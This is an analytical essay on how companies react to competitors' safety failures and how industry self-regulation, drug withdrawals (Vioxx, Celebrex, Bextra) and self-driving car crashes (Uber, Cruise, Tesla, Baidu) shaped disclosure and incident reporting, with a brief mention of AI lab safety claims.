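On December 3, 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The company's chairman said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." He had an interest in spreading the blame, but other companies agreed that they were at risk. A vice president at Dow Chemical recalled realizing that even a company with a perfect record would suffer from another's accident.

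Polls supported that fear. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries the public considers dangerous or untrustworthy.

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. All members had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what kinds of programs companies had to run but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without setting an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper.

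Each company assessed its own progress, without outside inspection, and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

### Did members behave better?

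King and Lenox compared members' pollution with that of other chemical companies, using federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and type in the same year. A firm's score therefore improved only if its emissions fell relative to those of similar firms.

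Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' by 0.045 points a year, a small difference equal to about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' annual changes. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, the estimated gap was 0.070 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance. This comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about the original members.

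King and Lenox also compared firms' total emissions, again weighted by toxicity, before and after the program began. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about 2. One possible reason is that the program turned public attention toward the companies outside it.

Firms that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to join. They had the most to gain from looking like everyone else, and nobody checked whether they had changed. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members were improving, but the study found no sign that the program was the cause.

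### Did the program protect reputations?

Barnett and King asked whether one company's accident harmed the others less once Responsible Care existed. They followed the share prices of 735 firms after 92 accidents, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the stock prices of other firms in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3% on average. Between Bhopal and the start of the program, the average drop was about 1.1%. After the program started, it was negligible.

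Barnett and King added the time since Bhopal to their model to test whether investors' memories of the disaster had simply faded, and it had no significant effect. They also found that the change came mainly from accidents at companies in the association. Before the program, an accident at a member company hurt other firms by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere. After the program began, the harm from members' accidents fell by about 1.1 points, which more than closed the gap.

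However, membership itself did not protect a firm from other companies' accidents. When a member's accident did less harm to other companies, members and non-members gained about equally, so a company could benefit without joining.

Barnett and King suggest that openness explains the result. Members gave thousands of plant tours and worked with local officials, so outsiders may have learned less from an accident. But the researchers did not measure how much members communicated.

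The two studies suggest that an industry body can protect its members' shared reputation, or "reputation commons", without measurably improving their conduct. This conclusion is tentative because King and Lenox measured toxic releases, while Barnett and King measured investors' reactions to accidents. If members had become better at preventing or containing accidents, investors would have had good reason to worry less about the industry.

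### Why sanctions matter

Pollution hurts a chemical company's reputation only if people learn of it and object, so King and Lenox argue that a trade association can try to change public perception instead of reducing pollution. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had existed since the 19th century to protect its members from harmful regulation.

The oil spill commission found a similar conflict at the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for drilling while lobbying against government rules. An industry representative told the commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any company could meet.

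King and Lenox conclude that a program like Responsible Care probably needs explicit sanctions from informed outsiders, who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it. They cite the NRC's backing of INPO as an example. But INPO also had fewer members, and they competed less with one another, so comparing the two programs cannot show how much the sanctions contributed.

Responsible Care later became stricter. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quotes the industry's response to the research that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program verified by third parties. Barnett and King note reports that the association had also begun to discipline some members.

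In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King describes later research that found members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. This finding fits the argument for outside checks and penalties, although the program had changed in several ways at once.

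## Drug makers since 1982: a rival's withdrawn product as market opening and as warning

A drug company, unlike a nuclear utility, can gain many customers after a rival's safety failure, because a patient whose painkiller is withdrawn usually needs another one right away. But drugs of the same type often act on the body in the same way, so the replacement may carry the same danger.

In the fall of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The company recalled the capsules nationwide. Competitors could not credibly call their own capsules safer, because a poisoner could have opened most other brands just as easily. That November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required all manufacturers to use tamper-resistant packaging for most over-the-counter drugs. The recall also hurt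 other over-the-counter drugs, according to 1989 research by Mitchell cited in *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes* (Collins, Simon and Tennyson, 2013).

The weakness in Tylenol's packaging was easy to see, and every company could fix it in much the same way. When Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, the problem was the drug itself, and Merck's main competitor spent months arguing that its own products did not have the same problem.

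### Merck withdraws Vioxx

Older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 promotes inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining. Drug makers developed COX-2 inhibitors to block only COX-2, so that patients could get the same pain relief with fewer ulcers. In the US, Merck sold one, Vioxx, and Pfizer sold two, Celebrex and Bextra.

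A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen. Scientists suggested that naproxen protected the heart, in which case Vioxx might be harmless. Merck kept selling Vioxx until September 30, 2004, when it withdrew the drug because a new study confirmed the danger. About two million people were taking Vioxx, and its sales had reached $2.5 billion the year before, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*.

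The next day, Pfizer announced that three long-term studies of Celebrex, with more than 6,000 patients, had shown no significant safety problems. Its president of worldwide development, Joe Feczko, said that "each Cox-2 inhibitor has a distinct chemical structure" and that the company would not expect the drugs to have the same side effects. Pfizer also began contacting wholesalers, pharmacy chains and insurers' drug managers to assure them that it had enough Celebrex to meet demand.

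Pfizer cited an FDA-sponsored study of 1.4 million patients in which people taking Celebrex had fewer heart attacks and sudden deaths than people taking high doses of Vioxx. PBS (2004) reported that the FDA researcher David Graham had found a statistically significant difference even at Vioxx's recommended doses. But these findings only showed that Celebrex was safer than a drug Merck had just withdrawn as dangerous. To learn whether Celebrex itself raised the risk, researchers had to compare it with a placebo. The three trials in Pfizer's announcement could help answer that question, but none had finished.

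Pfizer ran full-page newspaper advertisements about Celebrex's safety. It also sent a letter to health professionals in France. The French drug regulator banned the letter as misleading about heart risk and made Pfizer send a correction to all doctors and pharmacists. Prescrire's *Pharmaceuticals advertising* (2005) notes that French sanctions usually go no further than a published ban, which often comes after the campaign has ended.

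Besides advertising, Pfizer announced on October 18 a two-year study of its own drug in more than 4,000 arthritis patients who had recently had heart attacks, though it said it was already confident in the drug (United Press International, 2004). This was a serious attempt to check its product, but the study would not begin until the following year, and Pfizer was reassuring Vioxx's former patients in the meantime.

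### The trials that implicated Celebrex

Two months later, results came from one of the three trials Pfizer had cited, in which the National Cancer Institute was testing whether Celebrex could prevent precancerous growths in about 2,000 patients. On December 17, 2004, the institute reported heart attacks, strokes or heart-related deaths in six patients on a placebo, 15 on 400 milligrams of Celebrex a day and 20 on 800 milligrams. The institute put the risk at 2.5 times the placebo group's for the lower dose and 3.4 times for the higher one.

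Researchers stopped giving Celebrex to patients in that trial. Pfizer's shares fell about 11% during the day, erasing almost $25 billion in market value, according to HeraldNet's *Stock falls on Celebrex news* (2004). The company kept the drug on sale. Feczko pointed out that a similar Pfizer trial had found no increase in risk at 400 milligrams.

The evidence was thin, with only 41 events across the three groups, but it was persuasive because the same harm had already appeared with Vioxx. Garret FitzGerald, a cardiologist who had criticized these drugs, said the result settled the dispute over a "class effect", meaning a harm caused by the way a whole group of drugs works. Marie Griffin, an epidemiologist at Vanderbilt University, was more cautious and said the concern might apply only to high doses.

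*FDA recommends limiting COX-2 inhibitors use*, an article for clinicians, reports that Pfizer agreed to suspend its consumer advertising for Celebrex. It also reports that on December 20 the National Institutes of Health halted a trial in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, in which preliminary data showed some evidence of heart risk from naproxen. This evidence made it harder to explain away the results of the 2000 Vioxx trial by saying that naproxen protected the heart.

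The director of the National Institutes of Health also ordered a review of more than 40 ongoing studies involving COX-2 inhibitors that the agency was supporting. The review covered competing companies' drugs, none of which the agency sold.

### Bextra and the warnings of 2005

FDA advisers met for three days in February 2005 and narrowly recommended keeping Pfizer's Bextra on the market. In early April, Pfizer told financial analysts that sales of its COX-2 inhibitors were stabilizing. Two days later, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's COX-2 Safety Plan*, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, and the company suspended sales.

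Bextra brought in $1.24 billion in the United States in 2004 from nearly 12.9 million prescriptions, according to The Washington Times (2005). A combined analysis of earlier studies had linked it to heart attacks, though scientists disputed the strength of that evidence. Bextra could also cause severe and sometimes fatal skin reactions, a danger already described on its label, so its withdrawal does not show that all COX-2 inhibitors were equally dangerous. Celebrex stayed on sale with a boxed warning, the strongest kind the FDA requires, and the agency accepted that patients could safely take the lowest doses for short periods.

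The FDA asked for boxed warnings about heart risk on every prescription anti-inflammatory drug of this kind, including the older ones that blocked both COX enzymes. In October 2005, the European Medicines Agency (2005) reported no new heart concerns for the older drugs, though it had found safety issues with COX-2 inhibitors that June. Both regulators treated Vioxx's failure as evidence about its closest competitors, but they disagreed about how far that evidence applied to the older drugs.

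Investors then sued Pfizer over its earlier assurances, alleging that it had made false and misleading statements about the safety of Celebrex and Bextra, according to California Healthline's *Pfizer Suspends Sales of Bextra Amid Broader Efforts by FDA*. A lawsuit does not prove the allegation, but it illustrates how a company that praises its own safety risks extra harm if it later has a safety problem.

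### Where the customers went

Collins and colleagues tracked painkiller use through claims to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and a national survey that followed individuals for two years. After Vioxx left the market, use rose for some COX-2 inhibitors and fell for others. Patients took more older anti-inflammatory drugs and other painkillers. But total use across all these groups declined, so some patients apparently gave up this kind of treatment.

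The withdrawal produced both switching and spillover, and much of the gain went to drugs outside Vioxx's class. Collins and colleagues think it was reasonable for patients to move to other drugs after the news, but suspect that some overreacted and went without treatment that would have helped them.

Cawley and Rizzo (2008), in *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals*, used the same national survey to study withdrawals in six classes of drugs between 1997 and 2001. They found stronger evidence of the remaining drugs losing patients than gaining them. Heartburn and cholesterol drugs gained patients, while drugs for obesity, pain, high blood pressure and irritable bowel syndrome lost them. They argue that competitors are more likely to gain when the withdrawn drug had a large market share, few substitutes and a safety problem unique in its class.

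Vioxx had a large market share, so it met the first of these conditions. In October 2004 Pfizer was in effect betting that Vioxx met the last one too.

*Pharmaceutical Product Recalls* (Bala, Bhardwaj and Chintagunta, 2017) observes that a recall affects how doctors and patients see every drug in a category, and that competitors often respond with marketing to defend the whole category. A study of FDA safety advisories, quoted in the US magazine *Reason* (2011), found that companies whose drugs were covered cut their advertising and sales visits to doctors, but found no change among substitutes the advisories did not cover.

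### What investors expected

Jarrell and Peltzman's 1985 study included 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981 and found that General Motors lost value when its competitors recalled cars. Later research challenged the idea that recalls hurt competitors. Collins and colleagues cite two studies, from 1987 and 1994, that suggest car recalls had no effect on competitors, and another that found other tire makers gained when Bridgestone recalled its tires. They conclude that spillovers from drug withdrawals are generally weaker than the one Mitchell found after Tylenol.

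Even where competitors lose, the fall in their share prices could have different causes. Investors might expect frightened customers to avoid similar products, or the government to impose costly rules on everyone. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, tried to separate these explanations. The 18 events they studied included several recalls just before Congress tightened drug-testing requirements in 1962.

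News of dangerous side effects in the early 1960s lowered share prices across the drug industry, but sales of other drugs did not fall, so a loss of customers was unlikely to be the cause. European drug makers with little US business did not lose value, which suggests the cause was specific to the United States. In the 1970s and 1980s, when the stricter testing law was already in force, only the company that recalled a drug lost value. Dranove and Olsen conclude that the pattern fits investors' fear of new, more expensive testing rules, although they did not observe that fear directly.

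This finding implies that there is a limit to what a competitor can gain by presenting itself as safer. The competitor may persuade some customers to switch, but a new testing law will raise its costs too.

Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda (2002), in *Wealth Effect of Drug Withdrawals on Firms and Their Competitors*, found that a drug maker's shareholders lost money both when reports of bad reactions to its drug appeared and when it withdrew the drug. Shareholders lost less if many firms withdrew the same type of drug. The first company to withdraw a product may therefore lose more than those that follow, which is a reason to wait.

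### When a competitor's trial fails

Drug companies also learn from products that never reach pharmacies. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied 10,639 projects, each combining one drug with one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works, often in several hundred patients. Only about 16% of drugs that enter it win FDA approval.

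In Krieger's model, a company continues a project if

*p · V − c > V̄*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success would earn, *c* is the cost, and *V̄* is what the company could gain by stopping and using its resources elsewhere. A competitor's failure can change two of these numbers. If the competitor was pursuing the same disease, there will be fewer products to compete with, so *V* rises. If its drug acted on the same biological target in the same way, its failure suggests that the approach may not work, so *p* falls.

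Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs 20 and has a 30% chance of earning 100, and that the company will continue only if the project is worth more than 5. It is worth 10, so the company continues. If a competitor with a different approach to the same disease fails, the payoff might rise to 120 and the project's value to 16. If the competitor used the same approach, its failure might also lower the project's chance of success to 15%. The project would then be worth −2, and the company should stop even though it would have more of the market to itself.

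Krieger compared companies' decisions about projects in the six months after news of a competitor's failure with decisions about projects of similar age, for the same disease, that had no such recent news.

| Competitor's failed project | Change in how often companies dropped their own |
|---|---|
| Same disease, different approach | No detectable change on average |
| Different disease, same approach | Up about 18% |
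| Same disease, same approach | More than doubled |

Companies dropped about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so even a doubled rate means most projects continued after the news. A competitor's failure with a different approach encouraged companies to continue only where few others were developing drugs for the same disease. Companies reacted less to every kind of news when their own projects were in the final stage of testing, which fits the model, since by then they have more results of their own to rely on.

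Krieger found no rise in terminations during the nine months before the competitor's announcement, which suggests that companies learned from the competitor's failure and didn't just drop similar drugs at about the same time because neither worked. Further checks also pointed to learning. By a rough estimate, without this learning companies would have spent another 1,683 project-quarters on phase II trials, or more than $2 billion.

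In one case, the companies explained their reasons publicly. In spring 2018, Incyte announced that a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO blocker and cited the competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO blocker, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion purchase.

These companies reacted very differently from Pfizer in October 2004. Their drugs earned nothing yet and cost money to test, so heeding the warning saved them money. Pfizer's product had $3.3 billion in sales that year, and heeding the warning would have put that revenue at risk. The comparison covers just a few cases, but it suggests that companies learn most readily from a competitor's failure before they have much revenue to lose.

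### How regulators make lessons travel

US drug makers must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Because the agency receives reports about every company's drugs, it can notice the same reaction in competing products. But many reactions go unreported, especially when the harm also has other common causes. If an older patient with arthritis has a heart attack, the doctor may have no reason to suspect a painkiller. Trials with a placebo group were needed to show the danger of Celebrex.

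Factors other than a drug's risk also affect how many reports of harm it receives. David, Markowitz and Richards-Shubik (2010), in *The Effects of Pharmaceutical Marketing and Promotion on Adverse Drug Events*, found some evidence that heavier promotion led to more reports for certain conditions. A heavily advertised drug may therefore look worse than an equally dangerous competitor. In 2007 Congress directed the FDA to build a monitoring system, later called Sentinel, that searches insurance claims and medical records. Like airlines' flight-data monitoring, it can find problems that nobody reported.

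Trial disclosure gives competitors more detailed evidence, because companies must register many trials publicly and usually announce when they stop developing a drug. But Krieger notes that they need not publish detailed findings, and that papers may take years to appear. Without those details, a competitor may not be able to tell whether the harm came from the drug's intended action, which would probably put its own drug at risk, or from a side effect specific to that compound. Some companies never formally end a failed project and leave it listed as active.

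Once the FDA decides that several drugs share a danger, it can tell all their makers to warn about it. For the 2005 warnings, it used a template letter with blanks for the company and the drug. No manufacturer had to admit fault first, and none could gain an advantage by leaving the warning off. This process can be slow because regulators must first establish which drugs share the danger. More than six months passed between Vioxx's withdrawal and the FDA's announcement.

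The last of these tools limits what companies can say about each other's products. To call a drug better or safer than a competitor's, a company needs substantial evidence or substantial clinical experience, which usually means well-designed trials comparing the two. Before the withdrawal, the FDA had already told Pharmacia, which then sold Celebrex, to correct claims about the drug's safety relative to Vioxx (Pink Sheet, *Celebrex GI Safety, Warfarin Claims Over Vioxx Need Corrective Letter*).

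In January 2005 the FDA objected to five more promotions for Celebrex and Bextra. One advertisement used pharmacy records of about a million patients to suggest that people stayed on Celebrex longer than on ibuprofen or naproxen because it worked better. The FDA said the records did not show which patients had arthritis or why patients stopped taking a drug. Cost, insurance coverage or side effects could have explained the difference. An infomercial warned of the risks of over-the-counter painkillers but left out the risks of Pfizer's drugs.

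Such a rule would stop an AI lab from advertising a better safety record unless a fair comparison supported the claim. But the FDA often acts only after the public has seen an advertisement. By the time it sent its January letter, Pfizer had already suspended its consumer advertising because of the cancer institute's results. The letter also did not address Pfizer's newspaper advertisements promoting Celebrex's safety after the Vioxx withdrawal.

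## Self-driving car companies since 2018: crashes, public comparisons and withheld data

Self-driving car executives have claimed that their cars are safer than a competitor's within days of a crash, long before investigators established its cause. Drug makers, by contrast, need substantial evidence before they can advertise such a claim. Self-driving car companies have been slower to release the detailed records that would help competitors avoid the same crash.

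### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode, with a backup driver behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its tests. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo CEO Krafcik Has ‘A Lot of Confidence’*, the only other companies to pause at first were Toyota and nuTonomy, a self-driving startup. The chipmaker Nvidia, an Uber supplier, followed a few days later. Toyota said it was concerned about the crash's emotional effect on its test drivers, so its pause does not show that it doubted its software.

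Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, gave no sign of pausing. Six days after the crash, its chief executive, John Krafcik, took questions at a car dealers' convention. He expressed respect for Herzberg and her family and noted that investigations were still under way. According to KTAR, a Phoenix radio station, he then said of such situations that "we have a lot of confidence that our technology would be robust".

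Krafcik distinguished Waymo from Uber without disparaging Uber or accusing it of a particular fault. But news reports left out some of his caution. The Los Angeles Times (2018) wrote that Waymo's software "would likely have avoided" the death, and the Phoenix television station 12News reported that he had said Waymo's cars would have avoided that kind of crash.

Waymo had reasons to want the distinction. It was already carrying passengers in Arizona without safety drivers and planned to start a paid service that year. It had also sued Uber in 2017 over technology that an engineer had allegedly stolen, and the two companies had settled weeks before the crash. Insurance Journal (2018) noted that the crash had raised questions about self-driving cars in general and Uber's system in particular. Waymo could gain if the public blamed Uber, but distrust of the technology as a whole could hurt Waymo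 too.

Some evidence supported Krafcik's confidence. The New York Times had reported that Uber's cars could go only about 13 miles before a human had to intervene, while Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles in California. But the companies drove on different roads and could count interventions differently, and neither figure measures how a car would respond to a pedestrian crossing in the dark.

Two days after Krafcik spoke, Amnon Shashua, the head of Mobileye, published a more specific comparison. Mobileye, then owned by Intel, sells camera-based driver-assistance technology. Shashua had run Mobileye's software on the police video of the crash, and it detected Herzberg about one second before impact. He argued that newcomers were undervaluing the experience of established companies and called for a serious discussion of how to prove that self-driving cars are safe.

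At 40 miles per hour, a car travels almost 60 feet in a second, so detection that late might have made the collision less severe but probably would not have prevented it. Shashua used a poor recording, and a real car would have had better data. Still, the test mostly addressed the wrong problem. The NTSB found in 2019 that Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. The NTSB named the backup driver's distraction as the probable cause and criticized Uber's weak safety management.

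Krafcik and Shashua did not have these findings when they spoke. Other developers could later use them to check how their own software handled an object it could not classify, or how closely their backup drivers watched the road. It is not publicly known whether Waymo or Mobileye did so because of the crash.

### What Cruise did not tell regulators

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

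Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting with regulators. A law firm hired by Cruise found that they had tried to play the full video instead of describing the dragging aloud, and that poor internet connections had interfered with the playback. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it first saw ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

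On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. It recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

The penalties that followed concerned what Cruise had withheld:

| Authority | Penalty | Year |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | 2024 |
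| NHTSA | $1.5 million | 2024 |
| US Justice Department | $500,000, after Cruise admitted submitting a false report | 2024 |

These sums total about $2.1 million, while GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise. Losing its permits and the regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more than the fines. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

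Waymo benefited most from Cruise's failure. It kept operating in San Francisco while Cruise's cars were off the streets. State regulators treated the two companies separately, and in March 2024 they let Waymo expand to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco, over objections from local officials. In June 2024, Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone.

Waymo's most visible response was to promote its own record. In December 2023 it published a study reporting that its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo could use this data to set itself apart from Cruise without mentioning it. The study did not show whether a Waymo car could also drive off with a person underneath. It is unclear whether Waymo or Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tested for that fault after the crash.

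### Stalled cars in San Francisco and Wuhan

On December 20, 2025, a power outage hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company temporarily suspended service. The next day Elon Musk, chief executive of Waymo's rival Tesla, posted that "Tesla Robotaxis were unaffected by the SF power outage", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes dig at Waymo after San Francisco blackout*. He attached a video of the stopped Waymo cars.

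The comparison was also poor because Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers, who could steer through a dark intersection themselves. The Drive, a car news site, doubted that the claim was impressive. Musk did not say how often those drivers had taken over or how the software would have behaved without them. He also did not announce any tests of Tesla's system or changes to it.

Waymo told reporters that its cars treat broken signals as four-way stops, but that because of the scale of the outage, some had waited longer than usual to confirm that an intersection was safe. In a blog post a few days later, it explained that cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge of requests had caused delays. Waymo said it was updating the software so that cars would have information about a wider outage and proceed more decisively. Engineers at other companies could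 use that explanation to check whether a similar surge would overwhelm their own remote staff.

Riva, a passenger who got stuck in a Waymo during the failure, tried to order another the next day (Fortune, 2025). He thought the episode was unpleasant for other drivers but "better safe than sorry". His account doesn't show how many other customers switched, and a temporary stall is much less frightening than a fatal crash.

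A larger failure followed in China on March 31, 2026, when robotaxis operated by the technology company Baidu stopped on major roads in Wuhan. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, about 80 to 100 cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud system, which triggered a safety response that stopped them where they were. Other cars ran into some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours because neither the emergency button nor the phone in the back seat brought help. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu puts the number of cars at 100 or more and notes that police reported no injuries.

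Both incidents showed that stopping can be dangerous when many cars do it at once. Baidu's cars stopped because they lost their connection, whereas Waymo's were waiting for confirmation, so fixing one would not necessarily fix the other. But a company that had studied the San Francisco outage would have had good reason to test what its fleet did when remote support failed.

Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed closed for more than three months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China restored authorization for robotaxis in July after suspending it for several months. Any competitors covered by the suspension were also penalized for Baidu's failure. A draft national standard completed in June would require every self-driving system to handle a lost connection without relying on remote staff. Baidu's Chinese competitors, such as WeRide and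 Pony.ai, would then have to address the same weakness even if they had not looked for it. It is unclear whether they had, or whether they used Baidu's failure to promote their own services.

### What US companies must report

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes, a form of *incident reporting* (formal notice of a particular incident to a public authority). The order covers self-driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human stays attentive. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before impact and the end of the crash.

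At first, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025, gave them five days and stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes.

| Result of the crash | Self-driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days | Five days |
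| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report for this reason alone |
| Other property damage expected to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car crashed alone or struck another vehicle or object | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

A company must report a crash once it receives an allegation that meets the criteria, even if the allegation comes from a news story or a customer and the company has not verified it. A late, incomplete or false report can lead to fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

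The amendment also dropped several requirements that NHTSA considered unnecessary. Companies no longer have to file a report in months when they have no crashes, and two companies involved in the same crash usually need to file only one report between them. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the changes cut the industry's annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The order named 106 companies in May 2026, and the agency planned to turn it into a permanent regulation.

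NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal information and anything a company claims is confidential business information. Companies may make that claim about only three items: the name or version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA can reject a claim, but until it does, the claim can keep a narrative out of the monthly release.

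The narrative is often the most useful part of a crash report for a competitor. In Cruise's case, a form could have recorded that the car hit a pedestrian, but a competitor would have needed the narrative to learn that the car then drove on with her underneath. In 2026 the advocacy group Consumer Reports told NHTSA that redactions could hide critical details. Its national survey that January found that 89% of Americans thought companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

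The order also excludes near misses. NHTSA declined a request to cover them because that would increase companies' paperwork, whereas aviation's voluntary system exists mainly to collect them. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death, so it doesn't cover a car that stops at a dark traffic light, even if the car blocks an ambulance.

The order also does not require companies to report how many miles their fleets drive. NHTSA said the order was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. If one company reports 50 crashes and another reports 10, readers cannot tell which is safer without knowing how far each drove. They usually have to rely on the companies for that information.

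### Tesla's redacted reports

For almost a year, Tesla redacted the narrative of every robotaxi crash it reported, while Waymo, Zoox and other operators published theirs. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that Tesla had defended the redactions by arguing that competitors could use the information to judge its progress.

The secrecy also made it hard to compare the companies. In February, Fortune (2026) contrasted Tesla's missing details with Waymo's record of more than 127 million driverless miles, over which Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Tesla had published a figure of one crash per 6.36 million miles, but a human supervised the system in those cars, so the figure did not measure how safe they would be without supervision.

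In May 2026, Tesla removed the redactions from the narratives in all 17 robotaxi crash reports, which covered July 2025 to March 2026. In seven of the crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or barely moving. Fifteen caused no reported injury. On balance, the narratives helped Tesla's reputation, and Electrek argued that the company had harmed itself by hiding them.

In July 2025, a remote operator took control of a stopped Tesla and drove it over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a Tesla into a construction barricade. Other companies also rely on remote staff to help stuck cars, so these crashes gave them reason to check what their staff could see and how much control they had. Tesla had redacted the details of the first crash, and outsiders had to wait about ten months to learn them.

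Tesla did not extend this openness to its driver-assistance systems. Electrek later found that Tesla still redacted 99.9% of the crash narratives for those systems, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs. If most competitors can publish narratives without obvious harm, the argument for keeping them secret looks weak. Tesla may have had other reasons to withhold them, such as concern about lawsuits or bad publicity.

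### Waymo's lawsuit in California

Waymo published its federal crash narratives, but it had earlier gone to court to keep other safety information private. To operate driverless cars in California, it had to explain its safety procedures to the DMV. In October 2021, the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested those records under the state's public records law. Waymo supplied a redacted version, and the requester challenged the redactions. Waymo agreed to release some of the redacted material, but the DMV said it would disclose the rest unless a court stopped it.

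Waymo sued the DMV on January 21, 2022. Government Technology's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret* reports that the company wanted to withhold descriptions of crashes, its plans for emergencies, and what it would do if a car drove where it wasn't supposed to. Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret* adds that the material covered how Waymo analyzed collisions. Waymo argued that disclosure would help its competitors and have a "chilling effect across the industry" by discouraging investment in the technology.

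The judge weighed Waymo's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Order to Show Cause Re* (2022) called that chance "very high" and found that disclosure could do great harm by giving competitors confidential details of Waymo's designs and operations. The court saw no evidence that anyone needed the information urgently and blocked its release on February 22.

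The ruling is weak evidence that secrecy was the right choice. The DMV did not oppose Waymo's request, and the person who had asked for the records never appeared in court, so nobody argued that another company might use the information to prevent a crash. The decision was also preliminary and did not settle whether every redaction covered a trade secret.

### Why engineers treat crash data as an asset

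For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked with safety data, each at a different organization. Six worked for traditional carmakers or their suppliers, and most of the others worked for specialized self-driving companies. The interviews, held throughout 2023, covered how participants collected and used records of crashes and near misses, why they did or did not share them, and what they would prefer.

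All the participants had arguments for sharing data. One described self-driving cars from many companies repeatedly recording the same streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. But no participant reported using outside safety-critical data to design vehicles. They used public datasets for other purposes, such as training staff or comparing algorithms.

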